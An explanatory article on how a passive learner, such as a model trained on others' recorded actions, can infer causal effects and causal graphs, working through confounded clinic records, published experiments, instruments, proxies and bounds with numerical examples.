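# Learning causal world models by watching others act

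## What it means to learn causes without acting

Causal learning means finding out what would happen if someone changed something. Learners get some of their evidence from their own trials, as when a child pushes a cup off the table and sees it break, but much of it comes from watching others. According to *Causality in the human niche* (2025), people learn causal properties of the world from other people's actions and demonstrated interventions, and infer those people's goals as they do so.

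Many AI systems spend most of their training watching rather than acting. Language models learn to predict text that people wrote, and video models learn from footage that people filmed. Some proposals for safe AI would have powerful systems predict but never act. These systems raise three questions that are easy to confuse but need separate answers: what can in principle be learned about causes from such data, what trained systems have in fact learned from it, and whether a system that only watches is any safer.

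A passive learner trains only on data in which it did not choose the actions. An acting learner chooses actions during training and learns from their results. The demonstrator is the person or system whose actions appear in the data. A predictor is a passive learner that outputs probabilities instead of actions.

A "passive" learner has no control over the data it learns from, but the data may still include interventions. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026), passive learners watch a fixed sequence of evidence that includes interventions they do not control. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues ask whether an agent could learn to be a scientist by reading a textbook of past experiments, which would give an entirely passive reader many examples of interventions.

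In AI, a world model is an internal model that a system uses to predict how its surroundings will develop. The term is used loosely, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) distinguishes models that specify only what is likely to come next from models that specify mechanisms and so support the analysis of interventions. A causal world model correctly predicts what would happen if something were changed, as well as what usually occurs together. A model that has learned that umbrellas tend to appear shortly before rain may forecast rain well, but that association does not show whether putting up umbrellas would bring rain. Giving the model actions as inputs does not solve this problem, because predicting what follows an action is not equivalent to predicting its causal effect, as *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) stresses.

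### Graphs, mechanisms and do(a)

A causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and following the arrows never leads back to the same variable. A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable, which computes it from its direct causes and from background factors outside the model. It also assigns probabilities to the background factors. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, use a job-training programme as their example. Education and motivation influence who enrols, and education, motivation and enrolment together influence who finds work.

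An intervention, written do(a), sets a variable to the value a from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. In the model, this means replacing the variable's equation with a constant. If an official assigns people to the training programme, motivation no longer influences enrolment but still influences employment. This assumes that the other equations stay the same. Wang and colleagues call this assumption autonomy and warn that it can fail, for instance when giving a treatment changes how the patient behaves.

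An intervention can also be soft, meaning that it changes how a variable is determined without fixing its value, for example by adding random noise to it. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) define both soft interventions and those that fix a value. They argue that causal models are powerful because they describe the system under every intervention as well as when it is undisturbed.

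A confounder is an unrecorded common cause of an action and its apparent result. Motivation is a confounder in the job-training example if the record leaves it out. An effect is identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind, together with stated assumptions, would determine it uniquely. Collecting more data of the same kind therefore cannot make an unidentifiable effect identifiable.

### A clinic whose record misleads

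Suppose that half of a clinic's patients arrive with a severe form of a disease and half with a mild form. The doctors treat 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones. Among severe cases, half recover with treatment and 30% without it. Among mild cases, 90% recover with treatment and 80% without. The treatment therefore helps both groups. For every 1,000 patients the clinic's books look like this:

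| | Treated | Of whom recovered | Untreated | Of whom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 450 | 225 (50%) | 50 | 15 (30%) |
| Mild | 50 | 45 (90%) | 450 | 360 (80%) |
| All | 500 | 270 (54%) | 500 | 375 (75%) |

A learner with only the bottom row would find that 54% of treated patients recover, compared with 75% of untreated patients, so the treatment appears to lower the recovery rate by 21 percentage points. This difference is a sound basis for forecasting. Treatment is a sign that a case was severe, so learning that a patient received it is a reason to expect a worse outcome.

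It is badly wrong as a guide to action. If the clinic treated everyone, 250 of the 500 severe cases and 450 of the 500 mild ones would recover, which is 70%. If it treated no one, 150 severe and 400 mild cases would recover, which is 55%, so the treatment raises the recovery rate by 15 percentage points.

With severity in the record, a passive learner can get from the first pair of numbers to the second. Write s for severity, a for the action and Y for recovery:

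P(Y | do(a)) = Σₛ P(s) · P(Y | a, s)

The adjustment averages the recovery rates of the severity groups, weighting each group by its share of all patients. Wang and colleagues note that statisticians were already doing this in 1844, under the name of direct standardisation. The raw comparison uses the same recovery rates but weights them by each severity group's share of the patients who happened to get each option. That gives 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.54 for the treated and 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.75 for the untreated. Weighting the severity groups equally in both calculations gives 70% for the treated and 55% for the untreated.

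Besides the severity column, the formula requires that there be no other confounders and that the data have coverage, meaning that the demonstrator sometimes took each action of interest in each relevant situation. Here the calculation depends on the 50 severe patients who went untreated and the 50 mild patients who were treated.

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) uses an invented clinic to show how a record of other people's actions can mislead about their effects. The clinic's doctors give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment 1 to everyone else. Patients recover only below a certain age, which is somewhat higher under treatment 0. With one setting of the example's free parameter, the record shows no recoveries under treatment 0 and a 37.5% recovery rate under treatment 1. Yet 40% of patients would recover if everyone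 received treatment 0, compared with 30% if everyone received treatment 1. The record omits age, but adding it would not fix the estimate because no younger patient received treatment 0.

### Reading someone else's trial

If a research team took over the first clinic and tossed a coin to decide whether to treat each patient, severe and mild cases would fall evenly into both groups, and 70% of the treated and 55% of the untreated would recover. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes randomisation as replacing the usual mechanism behind an action with a source of chance that is uncorrelated with everything else in the system. The association between treatment and recovery then equals the treatment's effect on recovery.

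A student who reads the published trial twenty years later also gets 70% and 55%. She can infer the effect as well as the people who tossed the coin, even though she assigned nobody to anything. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) formally defines a learner from experiments as a rule that takes in experimental results and accepts or rejects a hypothesis, and the definition does not depend on who ran the experiments.

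Acting does not protect a learner from confounding, because confounding depends on how the action was chosen, not who chose it. The clinic's doctors chose every treatment themselves, but if they tally their own results without looking at severity, they will get 54% and 75%, just as an outsider would.

The student does need to know that a coin flip decided who got the treatment, and the table of results doesn't show this. Without the methods section, she has only a column of treatments and a column of outcomes, which could equally have come from doctors who chose treatments for their own reasons. She also learns only about the interventions the trial included, not about a second drug or a double dose of the first.

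### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2008) treats formally. Association questions are about which things occur together, such as how likely a patient who got the treatment is to recover. Intervention questions are about what an action would cause, such as how likely recovery would be if the clinic treated everyone. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in a case whose outcome is known, such as whether a patient who died untreated would have lived with the treatment.

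The answers differ at each level for a second invented drug, from Bareinboim and colleagues' 2020 report. Doctors mostly prescribe it to patients with a symptom that occurs only in people who naturally resist the disease. Of the patients who took the drug, 74% survived, compared with 32% of those who did not. Yet 25% would survive if everyone took it, and 40% if no one did. The record therefore makes a harmful drug look helpful, which is the opposite of the error in the first clinic's record. Of the patients who went without the drug and died, about 2% would have survived with it.

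A learner generally cannot move from one level to the next by collecting more data. For any structural causal model, there is another that produces exactly the same observational data but gives a different result for some intervention. This is part of the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which Bareinboim and colleagues prove in the same report.

In the first clinic, a learner that sees only treatment and outcome cannot tell whether the treatment helps. It sees that 27% of patients took the treatment and recovered, 23% took it and did not recover, 37.5% recovered without it, and 12.5% neither took it nor recovered. These figures fit the world described above, in which doctors decide whom to treat based on severity and the treatment raises the recovery rate by 15 percentage points. They also fit a world in which doctors assign the treatment by coin toss and it cuts the recovery rate from 75% to 54%.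 They fit a third world in which the treatment does nothing. Patients in that world come in four hidden types, in the same proportions as the four figures, and a patient's type determines both whether they take the treatment and whether they recover, so 64.5% recover whatever the clinic does. The treatment comes before the recovery in all three worlds, so knowing the order of events does not help the learner tell them apart.

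The proof uses this last device, a single hidden cause behind everything, when the recorded variables depend on one another. When they are independent, it uses an effect that the record doesn't reveal. In one of the report's examples, two unseen fair coin flips govern what happens to each patient, and treatment and recovery are statistically independent in the record. Yet treating everybody would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%, because the only patients the treatment would help are those who never receive it.

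The theorem still applies after we add a column for severity, because a world with another hidden cause could have produced the longer record. To get 70% and 55%, we have to assume that there is no such cause, and that assumption has to come from knowledge of the clinic.

Even a more powerful learner can't generally determine the effects of actions from observational data alone. In *The Causal-Neural Connection*, Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) construct a class of neural networks that can reproduce any structural causal model at all three levels of the causal hierarchy. They then prove that such networks can match the observational data perfectly and still disagree about what an action would do. They address this by building a causal graph into the network as a constraint.

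The gap between intervention and counterfactual is nearly as strict. It closes in special cases, such as fully deterministic systems, but for almost all models even perfect experiments cannot settle some counterfactuals. In the coin-toss trial, for example, the 70% and 55% recovery rates would appear if the treatment rescued 15 patients in every 100 and harmed none, but also if it rescued 45 and prevented another 30 from recovering. This does not matter for most planning, since a planner needs to know what an action would do, which is a question about intervention.

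The theorem means that causal conclusions from observational data need causal assumptions or, in the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's slogan, "no causes in, no causes out". Watching can still reveal causes when combined with such assumptions, and Bareinboim and colleagues caution against treating the theorem as a general impossibility result. Yang and Bareinboim, in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, accordingly describe causal inference as a procedure with three inputs: a question, some data, and a model that encodes the assumptions.

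Under strong enough assumptions, observational data alone can determine the entire causal model. Ibeling and Icard recall that this holds if every relationship is linear, the random disturbances do not follow a bell curve, and no common causes are hidden. Under weaker assumptions, the data may only narrow the size of an effect to a range.

The theorem also applies only to learners whose data are purely observational, and so do Pearl's well-known doubts about deep learning. A learner that reads reports of experiments does not meet this condition, even if it is entirely passive. The condition is easy to overlook, partly because technical papers often use "passive" and "observational" interchangeably.

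### What a passive learner may receive

The first question about a passive learner is what kind of data it has. Plain observation is one extreme, where the data come from a system that nobody acts on, such as the tides, the planets, or a disease before any treatment existed. Such data can support very good forecasts, but they belong entirely to the level of association.

Labelled experiments are the most useful data for a passive learner. They include randomised trials, laboratory notebooks and textbook accounts of past experiments, and they record what the experimenter set and how. From them, the learner can gain intervention-level knowledge of whatever the experimenters tried. For anything else, it must still combine data with assumptions.

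Records of ordinary decisions that include the actions taken, such as hospital files, driving logs and a shop's stock ledger, are far more plentiful. The behaviour policy is the rule, possibly with some randomness, by which the demonstrator chose those actions. Formally, these records are at the same level as plain observation. The 2026 introduction by Bareinboim and colleagues puts a physician's choices and the pull of gravity in one category because, in both cases, something other than the learner sets the action.

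In the introduction's shop example, an operating error that no one records influences both the manager's orders and the next day's stock. A world model fitted to the log gives a 10% chance that the shop will be full tomorrow if it is empty today and the manager orders nothing. If someone stepped in and blocked the order, the chance would actually be 82%. The numbers are artificial, but systems that learn from recorded decisions usually use logs of this form.

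The sparsest data, including most video, show behaviour without recording the actions. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (Schur, 2026) gives the example of a film of a television whose channel keeps changing. Somebody off camera may be using the remote control, or the set may be broken. A learner with only this film has to work out whether there was an action before it can work out what the action does.

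## What other people's recorded experiments settle about causal structure

A passive learner can learn the effect of a treatment from one published trial. It is harder to say how much the learner can infer about the rest of the causal graph, including arrows nobody set out to test, from a set of experimental records, each labelled with the variable the experimenters changed.

### Three graphs that look the same

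Suppose biologists measure the activity of three genes, X, Y and Z, in a large number of cells. All three rise and fall together, but among cells with the same level of Y, the level of X gives no information about Z. Three causal graphs fit this pattern. In the forward chain, X→Y→Z, X drives Y and Y drives Z. In the backward chain, X←Y←Z, Z drives Y and Y drives X. In the fork, X←Y→Z, Y drives both X and Z. In all three graphs, X and Z are connected only through Y, so holding Y fixed removes the association between them.

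Graphs that imply the same independences are Markov equivalent. Two graphs are Markov equivalent exactly when they link the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, a test that Verma and Pearl published in 1990 and Hauser and Bühlmann (2011) restate in *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes*. A collider is a variable with arrows from two others that have no direct link between them, as in X→Y←Z. That graph would stand out in the data because X and Z would be unrelated overall but associated among cells with the same level of Y. Inferring graphs from independences also requires an assumption called faithfulness, which rules out effects that cancel so exactly that connected variables look unrelated.

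The choice between the three graphs matters to anyone who wants to act. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) works through a linear version in which one unit of X adds b units to Y and one unit of Y adds c units to the third variable. Raising X by one unit then adds bc units to the third variable if the forward chain is true, and nothing if the backward chain or the fork is true. When the random disturbances follow bell curves, all three graphs fit the same data. Disturbances of another shape would distinguish the graphs without any experiment, and Ni shows that bell-curve disturbances also would if they all had the same variance. However, measuring one variable in different units is enough to break the equal-variance assumption.

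### What each experiment adds

Now suppose that another laboratory has published an experiment in which it set the level of one gene at random. The result depends on the graph:

| | Setting X changes | Setting Y changes | Setting Z changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward chain, X→Y→Z | Y and Z | Z | nothing |
| Backward chain, X←Y←Z | nothing | X | X and Y |
| Fork, X←Y→Z | nothing | X and Z | nothing |

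An experiment on Y has a different result under each graph, so a reader who finds one in the record can tell which graph is true. An experiment on X identifies the graph only if the forward chain (X→Y→Z) is true. In that case, Y changes when the laboratory sets X, which gives X→Y, and the other arrow must be Y→Z because Z→Y would create a collider that the observational data rule out. Under the backward chain (X←Y←Z) or the fork (X←Y→Z), setting X changes neither Y nor Z, so the reader learns that X doesn't affect the other genes, but not whether Y drives Z or Z drives Y.

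Hauser and Bühlmann generalise this reasoning. For a given list of experiments, two graphs belong to the same interventional equivalence class if they can produce the same sets of results across the whole list. This holds if the graphs are Markov equivalent and, for each experiment taken separately, still link the same pairs of variables after every arrow into a variable the experimenters set is erased. An experiment therefore fixes the direction of every arrow between a variable it manipulates and a variable it leaves alone, along with any arrows whose direction then follows. It does not fix the direction of an arrow between two variables that it manipulates together, so a new record may leave the class unchanged.

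The test requires the record to include, for every variable, some data in which nobody manipulated that variable. Hauser and Bühlmann show why with two variables. If the only data come from an experiment on X, the reader cannot tell whether Y causes X or the two are unrelated, because the experiment cut off any influence Y had on X.

These results concern hard interventions, which replace a variable's usual causes. Many laboratory methods are softer. RNA interference, for example, often only reduces a gene's activity. Yang, Katcoff and Uhler (2018), in *Characterizing and Learning Equivalence Classes of Causal DAGs under Interventions*, proved that soft interventions narrow the possible graphs to the same class as hard ones on the same variables if the record also includes undisturbed data. Comparing disturbed with undisturbed data helps distinguish cause from effect. Disturbing a cause shifts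 the effect's levels but not how the effect responds to the cause, while disturbing an effect changes the relationship between them but not the cause's levels. Without undisturbed data, soft interventions can be less informative. For example, two hard experiments, one on each of two linked variables, reveal the direction of the arrow between them, but two soft ones do not.

### When nobody noted what was changed

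An observer may know that a batch of data came from a disturbed system but not which variable was disturbed, as when an experimenter uses a chemical with an unknown point of action. Squires, Wang and Uhler proved in *Permutation-Based Causal Structure Learning with Unknown Intervention Targets* (2019) that, under certain assumptions, this observer can still narrow the possible causal graphs to the same class as someone who knows which variables were disturbed.

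This works because a manipulation changes only the mechanism of the variable it targets. Suppose the forward chain, X → Y → Z, is true and someone alters Y. The levels of X stay the same. The levels of Z shift, but the shift disappears among cells with the same level of Y, because Z still responds to Y as before. The shift in Y remains whether the reader compares all cells or only those with the same X, the same Z, or both. The method therefore counts a variable as a target if its distribution differs from the one in the undisturbed data no matter which other variables the reader holds fixed.

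The reader needs a batch of data known to be undisturbed, and there must be no hidden common causes. Squires and colleagues also assume that every manipulation leaves a trace of the kind just described, and they give an example in which one does not. Let Y equal X, which has a variance of 1, plus noise with a variance of 1. An experiment on Y halves the influence of X and raises the noise variance to 1.75. The variance of Y stays at 2 (1 + 1 before, 0.25 + 1.75 after), so Y looks untouched on its own. Without a label, both batches fit equally well with a world in which Y drives X and someone manipulated X, but a label naming Y as the target would rule that world out.

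Checking every set of variables is also slow. With 20 genes, there are 524,288 sets of other genes to hold fixed for each gene, so Squires and colleagues use a stepwise search that finds the graph and the targets together.

*Bayesian Causal Discovery from Unknown General Interventions* (Mascaro and Castelletti, 2023) extends the result to manipulations that give a variable new causes. In one example, a city limits car traffic according to the air quality at the start of the week, so air quality becomes a cause of traffic. The reader can still work out which variables the policy targeted and narrow the original graph as far as before. The new causes may remain ambiguous when the policy targets two variables that are linked to each other.

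### Hidden causes and feedback loops

When only a confounder links two variables, a pair of experiments reveals this, because setting either variable leaves the other unchanged. In larger graphs, however, soft and hard interventions are no longer equivalent when there are hidden causes. Zhou, Elahi and Kocaoglu (2025), in *Characterization and Learning of Causal Graphs from Hard Interventions*, consider a chain of three variables in which a hidden factor also drives the middle and last ones, and ask whether the first variable also affects the last directly. A hard intervention on the middle variable cuts the chain, so any remaining association between the first and last variables must come from a direct effect. A soft intervention leaves the chain connected, so the two stay associated whether or not there is a direct effect. How much a passive learner can find out therefore depends on whether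 other people's interventions were hard or soft.

Hidden causes are harder to deal with when some samples have also dropped out of the data. Hou, Park and Li (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Causal Discovery under Selection and Latent Variables*, proved that in this setting the record must, in the worst case, contain a separate experiment on every recorded variable. Even then it determines only a summary graph, which combines direct and indirect influences. For n variables, their method needs at most 2.5n² statistical tests, or 25,000 for 100 genes, whereas earlier methods could need exponentially many.

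Feedback loops undermine the basic rule that an experiment identifies the arrows around its target. Mokhtarian, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Experiment Design Approach for Cyclic and Acyclic Causal Models*, give control systems, yeast genes and the body's daily clock as examples of loops. Every variable in a loop influences every other, at least indirectly, so a change after an experiment may not show which links are direct. In the worst case, determining the graph requires at least one experiment that manipulates all but one of the variables in the largest loop at the same time. For a loop of five genes, that means altering four at once, which a library of single-gene experiments would not include.

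Linear systems are easier to analyze. *Near-Optimal Experiment Design in Linear non-Gaussian Cyclic Models* (2025) shows that, if the disturbances are not Gaussian, each single-variable experiment still reveals part of the graph and rules out every candidate graph that lacks it. *backShift* (2015) presents a method for learning linear feedback loops without a record of which variables were disturbed, as long as the feedback is weak enough for the system to settle.

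### Side effects and small samples

Gene-editing tools sometimes cut DNA in places other than the intended one. If an edit labelled X also hits Z, a learner that treats the label as correct may wrongly infer from the change in Z that X causes Z, so a wrong label can do more harm than a missing one. The remedy is to treat the true targets as unknown and estimate them along with the graph, as *Mixed-Integer Programming for Causal Discovery with Unknown Hard-Intervention Targets* (2026) does.

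The equivalence results also assume unlimited data. Ni points out that an association close to zero is easy to miss in a finite sample, so assuming that effects never cancel exactly is not enough. Many methods also run their tests in sequence, so an early mistake spreads to later decisions.

Pooling data from different experiments helps identify causal structure. Hauser and Bühlmann (2013), in *Jointly interventional and observational data*, fit a single graph and a single set of effect sizes to all the data, assuming that every experiment disturbs the same underlying system. For linear systems with bell-curve noise, this gives reasonable estimates even with one data point per experiment, and the estimate converges on the correct interventional class as data accumulate. A reader with many tiny experiments can therefore use them all, provided they concern the same system.

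### Large graphs

Real gene networks have hundreds or thousands of variables, and experiments cover only some of them. *Theoretical Guarantees for Causal Discovery on Large Random Graphs* (2025) analyses how many arrows a learner gets wrong when the experiments target randomly chosen variables. This setting suits a passive learner, which does not choose the experiments. The learner tries to put the variables in causal order, and its error is the share of true arrows that run against that order. It can place an arrow from A to B correctly if someone experimented on A, on B, or on another cause of B that does not also influence A.

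In dense random graphs, where each pair of variables has a fixed chance of being linked, the expected error shrinks towards zero in inverse proportion to the number of variables. In sparse graphs the expected error may not approach zero, but the error varies less between graphs as the number of variables grows, so the average becomes a reliable estimate of the error in a single graph. The same holds for networks with a few highly connected hubs, unless the hubs are too dominant. Simulations with 30 to 2,000 variables mostly followed this pattern.

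These guarantees hold even when there are hidden common causes, but they require that every experiment detectably shift everything downstream of it and that there are no feedback loops. They also apply to the best-scoring causal order. No known algorithm finds that order efficiently in general, so the simulations used an approximation.

### Experiments that reach the reader because they succeeded

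A properly run experiment can still mislead readers if they see only selected data, and the selection may happen before the experiment begins. *When Selection Meets Intervention* (2025) gives an invented example in which a study enrols only Alzheimer's patients. Blood glucose and hearing are unrelated in the general population, but both affect who develops the disease, so they are associated among the patients. A treatment that lowers glucose leaves hearing unchanged but alters this association. That pattern usually means the treatment acted on an effect rather than a cause, so standard methods wrongly conclude that hearing influences glucose.

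Selection after the experiment can imitate a causal effect even more closely. Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Characterization and Learning of Causal Graphs with Latent Confounders and Post-treatment Selection* that gene studies often keep only cells that pass a quality check, and that some clinical analyses keep only patients who attended more than 80% of their visits. Suppose that genes X and Z are unrelated, but a cell passes the check only if their combined activity is high. If an experiment suppresses X, the cells that pass will be those with unusually high Z. Suppressing X therefore appears to raise Z, while the relationship between X and Z among the cells that pass stays the same, as would happen if X caused Z. An experiment on Z can expose the error, because suppressing Z would also appear to raise X, and without feedback loops X and Z cannot cause each other.

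Journals can act as the same kind of filter. Suppose a useless drug is tested in 1,000 trials, each with 50 treated and 50 untreated patients, and every patient has a 50% chance of recovery. By luck, about 28 of the trials will show a recovery rate at least 20 percentage points higher among the treated. If journals print only those, the published trials will show an average benefit of about 23 points, even though every trial assigned its patients at random. Further trials filtered the same way would show about the same benefit. To correct the estimate, a reader would need to know about the other 972 trials, or at least the rule that kept them out of print.

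## When a demonstrator's hidden intentions distort the record

Published trials include a description of how the researchers chose each treatment. Ordinary hospital records list treatments but usually not the reasons for them, although doctors, like drivers and shopkeepers, almost always have reasons for what they do. Whether a passive learner can work out what the treatments do without knowing those reasons depends on what caused the reasons and what else they affected.

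### Three places for an intention in the graph

Suppose a doctor favours a drug because she trained at a hospital that used it. Her intention affects the outcome only through the recorded action, so the graph is intention → action → outcome. The patients who get the drug are otherwise just like those who don't, so comparing the two groups' recovery rates gives the drug's effect. Differences in habit between doctors also help the learner, because similar patients then get different treatments and the record includes the outcomes of each.

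Logs of a computer program's choices are often just as harmless. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) argues that the probabilities a learner estimates from its own interactions with an environment are also causal probabilities. The same is true for someone who reads the log later, as long as the program chose its actions using only information in the log.

A demonstrator's intention distorts the record when it reflects private information about the outcome. In the first clinic, the intention depended on how ill each patient was, so the graph contains the path action ← intention ← severity → outcome. Severity is a confounder if the files omit it.

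Even when a demonstrator has no private information, their intention confounds if it also drives unrecorded actions that affect the outcome. The path is then action ← intention → unrecorded action → outcome. Suppose doctors who know nothing special about their patients pick half of them by lot for an all-out effort. Those patients get a useless pill, which is recorded, and round-the-clock nursing, which is not. The nursing raises their recovery rate from 50% to 80%, while the other patients get neither treatment and recover at the 50% rate. A learner with only the records would credit the pill with the increase of 30 percentage points.

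Intensive care combines both problems. Doctors normally give more vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure, as septic shock worsens, but they withdraw these drugs when a patient moves to comfort care. Ren and Liao (2026) point out in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* that the historical records have no label for this change of aim. The decision to move to comfort care usually reflects a poor prognosis, and it leads doctors to stop other treatments too.

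In either confounding graph, recording the doctors' intentions would be enough to remove the confounding. Among patients for whom the doctors had the same intention, the treated and untreated would no longer differ in severity or nursing. But people mostly do what they intend, so few patients in each group would receive a different treatment from the one intended, which leaves little data for the comparison.

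### What the record settles without assumptions

In the first clinic, 27% of all patients took the treatment and recovered, and 37.5% went without it and recovered. Suppose the files omit severity and a learner wants to know how many patients would recover if the clinic treated everyone. Half of the patients did get the treatment, so the record already contains their result, and they contribute 27 percentage points. For the other half, the learner has no idea what the treatment would have done. Perhaps none of them would have recovered and perhaps all of them would, which adds between 0 and 50 points. The answer therefore lies between 27% and 77%. In general:

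P(y, a) ≤ P(y | do(a)) ≤ P(y, a) + 1 − P(a)

Here P(y, a) is the share of all patients who received option a and recovered, and 1 − P(a) is the share who received something else. If everyone were left untreated, the recovery rate would be between 37.5% and 87.5%. The true rates, 70% and 55%, fall inside their ranges, but so do many others. Treatment could lower the recovery rate by as much as 60.5 percentage points or raise it by as much as 39.5, so the bounds don't show whether it helps or harms.

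With two options and a yes-or-no outcome, the range for the effect is always 100 points wide and includes zero, whatever the clinic's numbers are. The record still halves the initial range of −100 to +100. The economist Charles Manski published these bounds in 1990. Any tighter bounds require an assumption about the doctors or the patients.

### Recording the reason, or a trace of it

Adjusting for severity gives the correct 70% and 55% if no other confounder remains. In their 2026 introduction, Bareinboim and colleagues call this condition "no unmeasured confounder", and the usual methods of learning from logged decisions assume it holds.

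The learner needs the demonstrator's reason only in its training data. *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding* (2026) studies systems whose historical data include variables that will be missing when the system acts. A learner whose historical data include severity can work out that treating everyone beats treating no one, even if it will never know how ill a new patient is. If it dropped severity from that data because it would be unavailable later, it would get 54% and 75% and recommend treating no one. The paper uses dropping such variables as its naive baseline, in experiments on synthetic data and a simulator of Alzheimer's disease.

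Often the records contain only a proxy for the demonstrator's reason for acting. Suppose a nurse notes whether each patient's condition seems severe, and the note is right 80% of the time, regardless of treatment. Adjusting for the note as if it were severity gives recovery rates of about 57% with treatment and 72% without. The apparent harm shrinks from 21 percentage points to 15, but the treatment still appears harmful although it actually helps.

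A learner that knows the note's error rate can do much better. Of every 500 treated patients, the nurse marks 370 as severe. If S of the 500 really are severe, then 0.8S + 0.2(500 − S) = 370, so S = 450. The same calculation for the treated patients who recovered gives 225 severe cases, and repeating it for the untreated patients rebuilds the whole table. This assumes that the note's errors don't depend on whether a patient was treated or recovered.

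When nobody knows the error rate, the learner can use a second proxy instead. This might be the referring doctor's guess at the severity, as long as its errors are independent of those in the nurse's note and the guess doesn't itself affect the treatment's success. The learner gives each patient a score that depends on the note and the treatment. It chooses the scores so that, among patients with the same treatment and the same referral guess, the average score equals the recovery rate. In the clinic, the scores for treatment are about 0.37 for patients marked severe and 1.03 for those marked mild. Half of all patients are marked severe and half mild, so the average score is 0.70, which is the recovery rate if the clinic treats everyone. The scores for no treatment average 0.55.

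Statisticians call such a scoring rule a bridge function. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) uses bridge functions to learn policies from several datasets when no single one is sufficient. The method requires assumptions about the graph and proxies that vary enough with the hidden cause. In the simplest class of models the paper considers, quadrupling the data halves the upper bound on the gap between the learned policy and the best one. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey with its own simulated benchmarks, reports that a proxy-adjusted method earned 65% more reward under confounding.

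### A second group of doctors

Doctors' habits offer a way round severity that does not require measuring it at all. An instrument is a variable that shifts the action, affects the outcome only through the action and shares no hidden cause with the outcome. Suppose a second group of doctors works at the clinic, and patients see whichever group is on duty. The second group treats 10 points more of both kinds of patient, which means all severe cases and 20% of mild ones. Overall it treats 60% of its patients instead of 50%, and 66% of them recover instead of 64.5%. Dividing the change in recovery by the change in treatment gives

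(0.66 − 0.645) / (0.60 − 0.50) = 0.015 / 0.10 = 0.15

This is the true effect. The learner needed to know only which group saw each patient.

The calculation is sensitive to small violations of its assumptions. If the second group also nursed its patients slightly better, and this alone raised recovery by one point, the estimate would rise from 15 points to 25, because dividing by 0.10 multiplies any error by ten. The roster must also be unrelated to how ill the patients are.

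An instrument measures the effect only on the patients whose treatment it changes, and they may not resemble everyone else. In *Compliance-Aware Bandits*, Della Penna, Reid and Balduzzi (2016) sort patients by their response to a recommendation. Always-takers take the treatment and never-takers refuse it whatever the recommendation, compliers follow the recommendation, and defiers do the opposite. With the duty roster in place of the recommendation, the compliers are the patients whom the second group would treat and the first would not. Half of them are severe cases, as in the clinic as a whole, so the estimate holds for the whole clinic. If the second group had instead treated 20 points more of the mild cases and no more of the severe ones, the same formula would have given 10 points, the effect on mild cases.

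Defiers cause a worse problem. Suppose the second group's treatment rate is 30 percentage points higher for mild cases but 10 points lower for severe ones. The group still treats 60% of patients overall, but recovery rises only to 65%, and the formula gives an effect of 5 points. This is smaller than the effect for either kind of patient, since treatment raises recovery by 10 points in mild cases and 20 in severe ones.

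A cautious learner might assume only that the roster is as good as random and affects recovery only through treatment. It could then compute Manski's bounds for each group of doctors and keep the overlap. With the second group as first described, the recovery rate would be between 34% and 74% if everyone were treated and between 37.5% and 87.5% if no one were. Treatment could therefore help or harm on average, so the 15-point estimate depended on the further assumptions about which patients' treatment the roster changed.

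### How strong would the hidden cause have to be?

A learner with no severity column, proxy or instrument can still use sensitivity analysis to bound how much the doctors' selection matters. Suppose that if every patient got the same option, the recovery rates of those who actually got it and those who did not would differ by at most d points, whichever option it was. Half of the clinic's patients did not get each option, so the raw rate for each is off by at most d/2, and the raw difference of −21 points is off by at most d.

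With d at 20, the effect must lie between −41 and −1, so the learner concludes that the treatment does harm. This conclusion is false because the true gaps in this clinic exceed 20 points. If everyone had been treated, 86% of the patients who went untreated would have recovered, compared with 54% of those who actually got the treatment. If no one had been treated, 35% of the patients who got the treatment would have recovered, compared with 75% of the rest. The larger gap is 40 points, so 40 is the smallest limit that is true of this clinic, and it allows any effect from −53.5 to +19.

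The exercise gives a useful threshold of 21 points. Anyone who believes the doctors' selection could account for a gap at least that large should not trust the apparent harm. The record isn't enough to tell whether they are right, but people who know how much doctors can see at the bedside may be able to judge.

### The greedy casino

The demonstrator's intention, treated so far as a nuisance to remove, can also be a source of information. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) shows this with an invented casino. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payouts, which here are two slot machines. Drink and blinking lights influence gamblers' choice of machine without their realising it, and the casino has set the payouts to exploit this. The four situations in the table are equally common.

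| Gambler | Lights | Natural choice | Chance of winning on machine 1 | Chance of winning on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Not blinking | Machine 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober | Blinking | Machine 2 | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk | Not blinking | Machine 2 | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk | Blinking | Machine 1 | 20% | 40% |

Someone who watches the casino floor sees gamblers win 15% of the time on each of the two machines. State inspectors, who assign gamblers to machines at random, find a 30% win rate on each, which is the legal minimum. Neither record gives a reason to prefer one machine over the other.

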